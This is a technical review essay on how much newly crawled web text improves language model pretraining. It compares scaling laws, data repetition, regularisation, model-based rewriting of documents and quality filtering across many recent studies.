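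The theory predicts the right shape for the curve but the wrong exponent. It implies that the exponent for data is *α*/(1+*α*), where *α* is the exponent for model size. The refit's *α* of 0.348 gives 0.26, well below the 0.37 that Besiroglu and colleagues found. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model also usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

A rival explanation is that a network approximates a smooth function over data that vary in relatively few ways, and more examples fill in the gaps between those it has. New text would then help mainly by refining familiar subjects instead of introducing rare ones. A forum post titled *neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* tries to unite this explanation with the first. Either mechanism produces a power law, so a developer can't tell from the falling loss which kind of text to look for.

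### Redundant text

Text that passes every test for duplicates can still add almost nothing. For example, the tenth report of a football match uses different words from the other nine but gives the same score and scorers. Chen and colleagues studied this with over 400 models of 20 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that loss flattened out sooner than a Chinchilla-type formula predicted. The formula's predictions were off by 0.8% on average for runs of 5 billion tokens and by 2.5% for runs of 500 billion. At a loss of two nats, a 2.5% error is 0.05 nats, which is more than any of the gains from doubling listed above.

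They blame this partly on redundancy. To measure it, they grouped similar documents into clusters and calculated a density, which is higher when documents are packed more closely together. The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains, had a density of 0.64. A deduplicated version had a density of 0.56, and a version they thinned out using the density measure had 0.47. Models improved more slowly as they were trained on more of the denser text.

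Some of their argument is weak. They point out that Llama 3 8B does worse than the older Llama 2 70B, but the older model is almost nine times as large. Their other explanation for the flattening, too many tokens per parameter, is already part of the Chinchilla law, in which the term *A*/*N*^*α* stays the same however much text a developer adds. Their improved formula has extra terms to adjust, so it should fit better anyway. Taken literally, their equation for redundant data implies that performance falls as the data grow, which they didn't observe.

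The comparison between denser and sparser text is more convincing, and it is relevant to repeated crawling. The Chinchilla law assumes that new text is like the old text and no more repetitive. If a later crawl mostly returns more text about things the collection already covers, its tokens will improve the model less than the formula predicts.

### Larger models gain more from new text

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that adding unique text helps larger models more. They trained models of five sizes on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens from the DCLM pool, and tuned the number of passes over the text and other settings for each of the 20 combinations. According to the formula they fitted to the results, going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.26 nats for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.44 nats for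 one with 1.4 billion. The best-fitting Chinchilla law gives 0.35 for both, because its separate terms for parameters and text imply that a given amount of extra text lowers the loss equally in small and large models.

Their own formula, called SoftQ, treats the two resources as a bottleneck. With *U* for unique tokens, it is

$$L = E + S^{\alpha/\rho}, \qquad S = \frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{U^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}$$

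In a very small model, the first term of *S* is much larger than the second, so adding text barely changes the sum. The second term dominates in a very large model, where the loss depends almost entirely on the amount of text, with the exponent *α*/(1+*α*) from the theories of Hutter and Michaud. The constant *ρ* controls how sharp the transition is between these two regimes. When Xu and colleagues fitted both formulas to the three smaller datasets and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens, SoftQ's predictions were typically off by 0.006 nats and the Chinchilla law's by 0.031.

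These models were trained on the same text many times, up to 64 in some runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues' models were trained mostly on fresh text, so the new results don't refute the old ones under the conditions of 2022. But other work also points to a link between the two terms. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models overfit faster when unique text is limited: they memorise it and get worse on anything else. *Skaling* (2026) found that a formula coupling model size and text extrapolated better than the Chinchilla law in most comparisons. If this carries over to today's largest models, the developers with the most computing power have the most to gain from new text.

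We can't use SoftQ to estimate how much they would gain, though. For an infinitely large model, Xu and colleagues' coefficients imply that going from 15 to 30 trillion tokens would lower the loss by 0.056 nats, eight times the Chinchilla refit's figure. They also fitted SoftQ to similar experiments from *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), and those coefficients imply a reduction of 0.004 nats. Both teams used DCLM text, but the estimated loss floors are 0.31 and 2.44 nats. The experiments are too small to locate the floor, since 15 trillion tokens is 37,500 times the size of Xu and colleagues' largest dataset.

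Kim and colleagues' own analysis is closer to what a crawler's owner would want to know. They estimated the lowest loss a developer could reach with a given amount of unique text and unlimited computing power, so the extra training that comes with extra tokens doesn't distort the comparison. Using between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, they found exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and floors of 1.89 to 1.96 nats. Extrapolated to 15 trillion tokens, these fits imply that doubling the unique text would lower the loss by roughly 0.013 to 0.021 nats, depending on the training method. But each curve has three coefficients and is fitted to only four amounts of text, and they expect the fits to be noisy.

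### What a small fall in loss means for ability

A difference of a few hundredths of a nat in loss can matter a good deal. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. That was more than seven points above DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which took about the same computing power to train but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The predicted difference in loss between the two is 0.026 nats under the refit and 0.046 under the unrounded 2022 coefficients. With either set, going from 15 to 30 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by a little over a quarter of that difference. Scores don't rise in proportion to the fall in loss, so this doesn't imply a gain of two points on MMLU.

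Benchmark scores tend to rise as the loss on unseen text falls. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of different sizes and several ways of stretching a limited dataset, and found that benchmark results depended only on this loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports the same for models trained on one fixed mix of text, although the curves differ widely between tasks, and on some tasks a lower loss can go with a lower score. The fixed mix is an important condition because adding text can change the mix. Another broad crawl probably wouldn't change it much, but a large batch of engineering theses would, and could improve a model's engineering by more than the average loss suggests.

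Small differences in loss are also hard to detect with benchmarks. Xu and colleagues tested a training technique that lowered the loss of their largest model by 0.03 nats, and the model improved on six of eight measures. The biggest gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 45% to 55%. Guessing gets 50%, so the gain is weak evidence of greater ability. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the gain was 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points on each score. A developer who added a year of crawls and saw no change in scores couldn't conclude that the text had no effect.

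Progress is even harder to see on tasks that a model nearly always fails. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving models varying amounts of help with each question. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without any, and this made it possible to forecast the scores of larger models. A forecast based only on unaided scores was too high for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy can follow a simple power law in computing power as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. Text and model size then grow together, so the result doesn't show what text alone contributes.

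The average loss also doesn't show how a gain is spread over tokens, which matters for rare abilities. A fall of 0.007 nats could mean that every correct token became 0.7% more likely, which nobody would notice. It could also mean that one token in a thousand went from a probability of 0.1% to near certainty while the rest stayed the same. Michaud and colleagues' measurements on Pythia suggest that real gains are at least somewhat concentrated. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models reached them on more tokens, but tokens with much higher losses accounted for most of the average.

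The measured improvement also depends on the test text. Researchers usually measure loss on a sample set aside from the training collection, so it covers the same subjects and years. If that collection ends in 2024, the measured loss will hardly change when a model learns about events in 2026.

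## Can text already collected stand in for new text?

A developer who stops crawling can keep training by repeating the text it already has or by having a language model rewrite it. The first few repeats lower the loss almost as much as new text would, and rewriting usually improves the model further. But new text becomes more valuable as the developer's computing power outgrows its collection, and neither method can supply facts that the collection lacks.

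### What a repeated token is worth

Before 2023, most large models were trained on their text only once, and some researchers advised against reusing any of it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* tested that advice with more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, some trained on the same text as many as 1,500 times. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained four times on 44 billion unique tokens. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

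The team summarised the results with a quantity called effective data, the amount of fresh text that would lower the loss as much as the repeated text did. They assumed that each pass over the text (each epoch) teaches the model a fixed fraction less than the pass before. With *U* for unique tokens and *R* for repeats, meaning passes after the first, effective data is

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

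and *D*′ takes the place of *D* in the Chinchilla law. The constant *R*\* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and the best fit was 15.39. The second pass is then worth 97% as much as fresh text, the fourth 85%, the sixteenth 39% and the fortieth 8%. However long the training, effective data never exceeds 16.4 times the unique text.

Suppose a developer with 10 trillion unique tokens could crawl another 10 trillion. The table compares the 10-trillion-token collection with the 20-trillion-token one in runs that process the same total number of tokens, so that the effect of extra text isn't confused with the effect of longer training. Amounts are in trillions of tokens.

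| Tokens processed | Effective data from 10 unique | Effective data from 20 unique | Fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 0.0005 |
| 160 | 105.8 | 132.5 | 0.0013 |
| Unlimited | 163.9 | 327.8 | 0.0031 |

The last column uses the coefficients that the 2023 team fitted for C4. With the rounded Chinchilla coefficients from 2022, the values are a little more than twice as large, at about 0.001 nats for the shorter run and 0.003 nats for the longer one.

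Doubling the unique text barely lowers the loss in a training run of 40 trillion tokens. That is a realistic size, since *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The usual scaling law makes the doubling look much better because it also doubles the amount of training. With the same coefficients, going from one pass over 10 trillion tokens to one pass over 20 trillion lowers the loss by 0.0084 nats, and a second pass over the original 10 trillion would give 98% of that reduction.

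New text becomes more useful as computing power grows relative to the amount of text already collected. In a training run four times as long, the same 10 trillion new tokens lower the loss by almost three times as much, because without them the run would repeat the old text up to a sixteenth pass instead of a fourth.

These figures extrapolate a long way, from at most 178 billion unique tokens to 10 trillion. They also leave out a second part of the formula, which discounts parameters in models that are too large for their text. With 10 trillion unique tokens, that discount would begin at about 510 billion parameters, and larger models would gain more from new text than the table shows. The formula may also underestimate the harm from repeating text. The 0.5% gap in the comparison above is about 0.01 nats, but the formula predicts about 0.004.

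The same team also found that filling part of the training set with Python code could double the effective amount of text, even when models were tested on ordinary language.

### When repetition does harm

The 2023 formula can't describe overfitting because its value for effective data never falls as repeats are added. The 2023 team saw some models get worse with more passes and left most of those runs out of the fit.

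Lovelace and colleagues corrected the formula in May 2026 by adding a penalty for overfitting. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, with every repeated token counted as new. The last term is the penalty for repetition, which grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token. *P* is a constant fitted to the runs. A more flexible version has four constants, and in it each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before. Even the version with one constant fits the 2023 team's own runs better than the 2023 formula does.

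They also tested the laws by using them to choose how to train models. For a given amount of text and computing power, they trained a model with the size and number of passes that each law predicted to be best. The table shows parameters × passes, followed by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Unique tokens | Training operations | Chinchilla law | 2023 formula | Lovelace and colleagues |
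|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280M × 12: 25.31 | 500M × 7: 23.91 | 700M × 5: 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390M × 8: 18.95 | 550M × 6: 18.65 | 700M × 5: 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700M × 10: 20.44 | 950M × 7: 19.34 | 2.2B × 3: 17.73 |

The new law gave the best model each time, beating the 2023 formula by 0.01 to 0.09 nats. The last two rows use the same amount of text, but the final row uses twice the computing power. Someone following either older law would have spent that extra computing power on a worse model.

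The 2023 team had instead recommended smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues trace this recommendation to a mistake in the Chinchilla coefficients, which the 2023 team had fitted to data from someone else's experiments. Those coefficients explained only 71% of the variance in the 2023 team's own single-pass runs. The refitted coefficients explained 99%, and with them the supposed disadvantage of large models almost disappeared.

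The penalty makes new text more valuable than the effective-data table suggests. In the 40-trillion-token run, going from 10 to 20 trillion unique tokens cuts the repeats from three to one and halves the number of parameters per unique token, so the simplest version of the penalty falls by five sixths. In the 160-trillion-token run, it falls by about three quarters, but from a much higher level, so the reduction is almost five times as large. We can't convert these reductions into nats because nobody has measured *P* at anything like this scale. The penalty is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more from added text.

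### Training that withstands more repetition

A developer can reduce the penalty without new text by increasing weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and makes it harder for a model to memorise particular documents. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 reduced *P* by about 70%. The stronger setting gives a higher loss in a single pass, so it helps only when the model trains on the same text repeatedly. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, the stronger setting lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

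Kim and colleagues took this further in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. With 200 million tokens and standard weight decay, the loss eventually rose as they added parameters or passes over the data, and the lowest loss they reached was 3.75 nats. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the standard value. With it, the loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. They then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models (an ensemble), which lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

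The standard method would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to match that last figure, which assumes infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it performed as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. Using an ensemble takes more computation because every model in it has to process every question. But a single model of 300 million parameters, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

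They also report a gain of 17.5 times in a test on mathematical text, but this result is less convincing. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion. However, the single model used an earlier paper's settings. Just reducing the batch size (the amount of text processed per step) had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and it might have helped the larger run too.

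Xu and colleagues add a different kind of regularisation, the term for methods that reduce overfitting. At each step the model predicts the next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden, and training adds the two losses together. With tokens missing, the model can rely less on memorised strings. At 200 to 400 million tokens of unique text, adding this method to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Each step needs more computing power, so the method suits developers who have enough chips but too little text.

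If the factor of 1.3 held for a developer with 15 trillion tokens, it would be equivalent to adding 4.5 trillion new ones, or 45 monthly crawls that each yield 100 billion. Nobody has shown that it holds at that scale. Kim and colleagues expect their gains to persist with more text because the curves for their three training methods have similar exponents and floors. However, their largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens.

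New text would still be useful even if these gains do carry over. Suppose a method makes each unique token as useful as *m* tokens. The reducible part of the loss is then proportional to (*mU*)^−*α*, and doubling *U* lowers the loss *m*^−*α* times as much as it would without the method. With *m* = 5.17 and the exponent of about 0.235 that Kim and colleagues found, this factor is 0.68, so doubling the unique text still brings about two thirds of the former benefit.

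### Larger collections and mixtures

The 2023 formula uses the same *R*\* for every dataset, but Yan and colleagues argue that larger datasets can be repeated more times. They proved this for linear regression, a much simpler learning problem. With *n* examples, each pass helps almost as much as the same amount of new data, as long as the number of passes is small compared with log *n*. After many more passes, the only remaining error comes from random peculiarities of the sample, which further passes can't remove. The log *n* limit depends on training with a constant step size, and it may be different when the step size shrinks during training, as it usually does in practice.

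Their test on language models points the same way. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on five datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, for 100 passes each, and recorded how many passes it took for repeated text to be worth only 75% as much as the same amount of fresh text. Their fitted line gives 5.2 passes for a billion tokens, and at most two more for each tenfold increase in the dataset. The 2023 formula gives about 11 passes for any dataset. Their line would reach up to a dozen or so passes at 10 trillion tokens, but that means extending it to 5,000 times the size of their largest dataset.

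Text can also be repeated more times usefully when it is mixed with plenty of fresh text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran over 2,000 training runs in which one source was scarce and another practically unlimited, such as 50 million German tokens mixed with English. The loss on the scarce source was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 repetitions. Larger models overfitted sooner, but their lowest loss was still below that of smaller models. The models had 101 to 805 million parameters, so the number of safe repetitions could be lower for a very large model. A developer who is short of only one kind of text, such as German or mathematics, can therefore rely on repetition more than the formulas for a single dataset suggest.

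Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Data, Faster Training* that repeating data can even be better than using fresh data when training small networks on artificial tasks such as modular addition. They didn't test this in language pretraining.

### Rewriting documents

Rephrasing means having a language model rewrite a real document and then training on the new version. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues first sorted their Common Crawl documents by quality score. They cut each document into segments of whole lines, because the rewriting model tended to oversimplify longer passages. The rewriter was Mistral NeMo, an openly available model with 12 billion parameters.

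The instructions depended on the quality of the document. For poor pages, they called for clean prose in the style of Wikipedia. For good pages, they also called for questions with answers, a condensed version, a passage containing only the useful knowledge, and a list of key facts. A program then removed unfinished outputs, outputs under 50 tokens, and openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version". The 451 billion tokens of good text yielded about 1.5 trillion tokens of rewrites, and the 403 billion tokens of poor text yielded another 336 billion.

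To compare rewriting with repetition, Su and colleagues trained models of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One model was trained on eight copies of the good documents, and another on four copies plus rewrites in place of the other four. The average score over ten tests was 55.8 with copies alone and 56.7 with the rewrites. In a separate pair of models, rewriting the poor documents raised the average from 52.5 to 54.0, although the score on MMLU fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Because they trained only one model per mixture, differences of about a point are weak evidence. They suspect that the rewriter introduced some false statements, but they didn't check the rewrites for accuracy.

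Datology AI's *BeyondWeb* reports larger gains. The company sells data curation, including BeyondWeb. Its researchers trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, 60% from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset, and 40% from rewritten documents. The average score over 14 tests was 7.1 points higher than with RedPajama alone and 2.6 points higher than with Nemotron-CC's rewrites of good documents. Some of the 7.1 points must come from better source documents rather than from rewriting, because the researchers rewrote a carefully selected part of the DCLM pool, not RedPajama itself.

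Their comparisons between kinds of generated text are more informative. Training on a model's continuations of web documents was little better than repeating the documents. Rewriting everything in one style helped only early in training, while using a mixture of styles kept helping. Larger rewriting models produced better text up to about 3 billion parameters, with little gain beyond that.

Other work tries to find the best way to rewrite text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares instructions, rewriting models and source texts separately, then uses the best combination to create FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) retrains the rewriter when the model trained on its output stops improving. The rewriter is rewarded for staying faithful to the source and for covering what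 the model hasn't yet learned.

### How much new text a rewrite replaces

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured how much new text it would take to match the benefit of rewriting existing text. They started with 164,000 web documents (200 million tokens) and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each one up to 32 times as a Wikipedia article. They then trained models of 300 million parameters on a mixture of originals and rewrites, and measured the loss on ordinary web text. To make the comparison fair, they tuned the number of passes over the data and the weight decay for every model, including the one trained without rewrites.

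Rewriting each document 32 times lowered the loss from 3.55 nats to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much original text. The loss seemed to level off there. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens each and totaled about 3.7 billion. They lowered the loss as much as roughly 96 million tokens of new web text would have, so matching each new token took almost 40 rewritten ones.

Arranging the generated text differently gave better results. Joining all versions of a document into one long "megadocument", with the original at the end, raised the factor to 1.64. Inserting generated explanations into the original, each showing how the next part followed from what came before, raised it to 1.80. Both methods also showed less sign of levelling off.

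| Method | Multiple of the unique text | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 2.29 | Standard weight decay |
| The same with ensembles | 5.17 | Standard weight decay |
| Hiding random tokens | 1.3 | Strong weight decay |
| 32 rewrites per document | 1.48 | Strong weight decay |
| Inserted explanations | 1.80 | Strong weight decay |

All these figures come from datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens. A developer can't simply multiply them together, because several of the methods work by preventing the same kind of memorisation. However, Kim and colleagues did find that ensembles still helped after rewriting.

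The largest controlled test of rewriting is *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). It added the share of rewritten tokens to the Chinchilla law and counted the compute needed to produce them. A rewriter with *Nᵣ* parameters needs about 4*Nᵣ* operations per rewritten token, and training a model with *N* parameters on that token needs 6*N*. A rewriter much smaller than the model being trained therefore adds little compute, while one of the same size adds two thirds to the compute needed for each rewritten token.

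They fitted the law to small models and used it to choose the mixture for a model with 22 billion parameters. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10% for the smallest runs to 32% for the larger model. At 32%, the model's average loss over 16 kinds of text was 0.983 bits per byte, within 1.1% of their prediction. The same model without rewrites had a loss of 1.061.

Most of that gain came on text other than ordinary web pages. Adding rewrites lowered the loss on programming languages from 1.106 to 0.694, but on C4's English text the loss was 0.828 with rewrites and 0.827 without. The original documents came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages with little code, and the rewriter had been trained on a good deal of code. Rewriting documents from the DCLM pool also helped, but less.

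### New information or easier learning?

The result for code raises the objection that a rewriter trained on other text can pass on some of what that text contained, which researchers call distillation. The developer would then benefit from somebody else's crawl. Most of the experiments above can't rule this out. Kim and colleagues, for example, used a rewriter with about 27 times as many parameters as the model they were training.

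Roberts and colleagues ran a second set of experiments to deal with this. They trained the rewriter themselves, on the same 5 billion tokens as the final model and with the same number of parameters. They taught it to follow instructions using another model's rewrites of 1,000 documents, about 7 million tokens, so little outside knowledge could get in. At all four sizes from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, models trained on originals and rewrites reached a lower loss than the best model trained on originals alone, even counting the compute used to generate the rewrites. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites was 13% when the total compute equaled three passes over the originals, and 71% when it equaled 24.

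Without rewrites, these models began to overfit after three passes, so stronger regularisation might have closed part of the gap. But Kim and colleagues got better results with rewrites than with careful regularisation alone, so weak regularisation probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In their earlier work with 200 million tokens, they trained a model on the original text mixed with text generated by another model of the same size. It reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained only on the originals, even though the generated text couldn't contain anything that wasn't in the originals.

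Rewriting collected text can help a model learn more of what it contains, because a few passes over a document don't teach a model everything in it. A new wording is harder to memorise word for word, and a question with its answer makes explicit something that the page may only have implied. Kim and colleagues also found that models trained on more generated text could go over the original documents more times before they overfitted. However, a rewriter that has learned only from the collected text cannot add facts about the world to it.

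This helps, and on the evidence so far it is a better use of computing power than a tenth pass over the same words. But it can't supply information found only in new pages, such as the result of an election held after the last crawl.

### Model collapse

If each model is trained only on text generated by the one before, errors build up and rare material disappears, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose one page in a million mentions a certain fact, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If a developer uses it to generate a million pages, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case no later model can learn it.

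This would matter a great deal to a developer who hoped to replace all web text with generated text, but the methods above rewrite real web pages. Any rare fact on a page is in the rewriter's input, though the rewriter sometimes leaves it out. Datology considers collapse a risk mainly when a model instead writes new textbooks or stories from its own knowledge.

Keeping the original text in the training set provides further protection. Kim and colleagues think their model outperformed the one that generated its text because they mixed real text with the generated text. Roberts and colleagues cite a study of more than a thousand models in which the best mixtures had about 30% rephrased text, and models trained only on rephrased text did worse than models trained on real pages.

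These experiments mostly cover a single round of generation, while collapse takes several. None of them tested what happens when a developer trains each new rewriter on the previous one's rewrites. Mistakes could also spread before anything collapses, because a false statement in one rewrite can end up in the training set of every later model. A developer that stores its original crawls can at least start each round from them. Roberts and colleagues went further and used only pages that Common Crawl had collected before 2023, when far less of the web was machine-written.

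## Does a larger crawl help when most pages are thrown away?

A larger crawl can improve a model even if it is trained on the same amount of text, because the developer can choose that text from a larger pool. In the earlier example of a training run limited to one trillion tokens, doubling the pool from 10 to 20 trillion lets the developer keep the best twentieth instead of the best tenth. The benefit depends on how much better the best twentieth is than the best tenth, and on whether a classifier can find it.

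### What a stricter cut is worth

A simple model gives a rough idea. Let the documents' value for training follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the classifier's scores have a correlation of *r* with that value. If the developer keeps a share *k* of the documents, their average value is

$$\bar{v} = r\,\frac{\varphi(z_k)}{k}$$

where *z*ₖ is the point on the bell curve with a share *k* of the documents above it, and *φ*(*z*ₖ) is the height of the curve at that point.

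| Pool (trillion tokens) | Share kept | Average value, perfect classifier | Average value, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 5% | 2.06 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 2.5% | 2.34 | 1.17 |

With a perfect classifier, doubling the pool from one to two trillion tokens raises the average by 0.80, but doubling it from 10 to 20 trillion adds only 0.31. If the classifier's correlation is 0.5, the second doubling adds 0.15. Keeping the pool at 10 trillion tokens and improving the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 would do slightly better than that doubling, giving an average of 1.05.

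Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) report scores in *CRAW4LLM* that allow a rough check of the bell curve's prediction. They trained models with 411 million parameters on 20 million web pages each and averaged the results of 23 tests, on a scale where guessing scores zero. Without selection, the score was 0.175. Choosing the best half of 40 million pages raised it to 0.196, and sampling from the top tenth of 900 million pages raised it to 0.224. The first increase was 44% of the total gain, close to the 45% that the bell curve predicts. Some of this agreement must be luck, since three reading tests account for more than half of the first increase.

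The bell curve favours large pools in two ways. It has no upper end, so a larger pool always contains better documents, and it assumes that the classifier ranks good documents as reliably as it spots bad ones. If a classifier recognised junk perfectly but couldn't rank the rest, and 80% of the pool were junk, the "best" tenth and the "best" twentieth would both be random samples of the same good fifth. Doubling the pool while keeping the same number of documents would then not improve their quality.

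Real classifiers are somewhere in between. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that a classifier trained to tell a small reference set from ordinary web pages ranks a document by its probability of appearing in the reference set divided by its probability of appearing on the ordinary web. A document can therefore score well mainly because it is unlike the ordinary web. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections from a large pool, without repeating any text. With four of five reference sets, accuracy on school science questions generally kept rising as the selection got stricter. With the fifth, a collection of mathematical pages, the strictest selection lowered accuracy, probably because the text had become too specialised.

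But the stricter cuts often made the models worse at predicting the reference set itself. The loss on it was usually lowest at a fairly loose cut, and for two of the reference sets the strictest cuts gave a higher loss than the unfiltered pool. So a developer who uses a larger crawl to filter more strictly can raise test scores but also increase the loss on the reference set.

Classifiers also differ in which documents they rank highest. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduced BETR, which scores documents by their similarity to questions from chosen benchmarks. Two versions of BETR, aimed at different benchmarks, and the DCLM classifier had only 19% of their top tenth in common. On the ten benchmarks BETR was aimed at, 7-billion-parameter models averaged 66.5 with BETR, 64.8 with DCLM's classifier and 63.3 without selection. On 39 other benchmarks,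 the BETR model scored 44.2 and the DCLM model 46.3. A larger pool helps most on the kinds of task that the classifier selects for.

### Are the extra pages as good as the old ones?

The example of 10 and 20 trillion tokens assumes that the added text is as good as the text the developer already has. Hugging Face found a reason to doubt this when it built FineWeb from more than 90 crawls. The team first removed from each crawl every document that closely matched one in a later crawl, which left 4 trillion tokens. To the team's surprise, a model trained on a sample of these tokens did hardly better than one trained with the duplicates left in.

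The team then looked at a crawl from late 2013, which had lost 90% of its text this way. A model trained on text they had removed did better than one trained on the 10% they had kept. The kept text had more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. When they removed duplicates only within each crawl, they kept 20 trillion tokens and got clearly better results. Their explanation is that removing enormous groups of copies helps, but a page with no match in any other crawl tends to be worse than average.

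Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, saw the same pattern in the DCLM dataset. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens chosen in different ways. A random sample gave an average score of 44.4 over 22 tests. Removing near-copies across the whole dataset before sampling lowered the score to 41.7. Keeping one copy of each document that had at least seven copies raised it to 45.8, although this rule discarded over 96% of the documents. Documents that are copied or collected many times apparently tend to be of higher quality.

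This result may not apply to the new pages in the next crawl. Hugging Face worked backwards, so what remained of the 2013 crawl was mostly text that later crawls no longer found. The new pages in a fresh crawl include some that will soon disappear and others that later crawls will fetch a hundred times. Hugging Face also suggests that better quality filters could remove much of the bad text. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that text is valuable just because no earlier crawl contained it.

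Duplicates also make pools look larger than they are. Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33% of a small version of the DCLM dataset and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. The larger version therefore had only about five times as many distinct documents.

### Repeating the best tenth

Strict filtering can leave too little text for a long training run. The developer can then repeat the best documents or include worse ones. Fang and colleagues compared these options using RefinedWeb, a lightly filtered version of Common Crawl, and the tenth of it that DCLM's classifier scored highest. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on 252 billion tokens. Ten passes over the top-scoring tenth gave higher test scores than one pass over ten times as much text from RefinedWeb, and the result held at several smaller compute budgets.

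The results of training on the same data repeatedly depended on the weight decay. The average score after ten passes was 52.3 with the best weight decay and 48.9 with the default. The best value grew roughly with the square root of the number of passes.

The same experiments show what a larger pool would have added. If a developer always keeps the best tenth and trains on 252 billion tokens, a pool twice as large means half as many passes:

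| Pool before selection (billion tokens) | Passes over the best tenth | Score, default weight decay | Score, best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 252 | 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |
| 504 | 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 1,260 | 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 2,520 | 1 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

Doubling the smallest pool raises the score by 4.3 points with the default training setting but only 1.6 with the best one. A further fivefold increase adds 1.1. Better training settings therefore remove most of the apparent need for a larger crawl in the first row.

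Fang and colleagues warn that their main result may reverse when text is much scarcer than computing power. In that case, they expect a few passes over all of RefinedWeb to beat many passes over its best tenth. Larger models trained on the same number of tokens also tolerated fewer repeats.

They suggest repeating individual documents according to their quality instead of repeating the whole selection equally. They compared two ways of choosing 138 billion tokens from a sample of 280 billion that already contained many duplicates. Including up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the others scored 41.2, while maximising the variety of documents scored 40.4.

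Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, extended the work to German, where developers don't have trillions of further tokens to use. They filtered the 496 million German documents in FineWeb2 with three classifiers, for coherence, information and educational quality. About 5% of the documents passed all three, which left 28 billion tokens. A model with 350 million parameters trained for 3.6 passes over this filtered set averaged 39.2 on six tests, compared with 34.4 for a model trained once on 100 billion random tokens. With a billion parameters, the lead was 5.1 points. At 350 million parameters, the model trained on the filtered set was still ahead when they doubled the training to 7.2 passes and trained the other model on another 100 billion new tokens.

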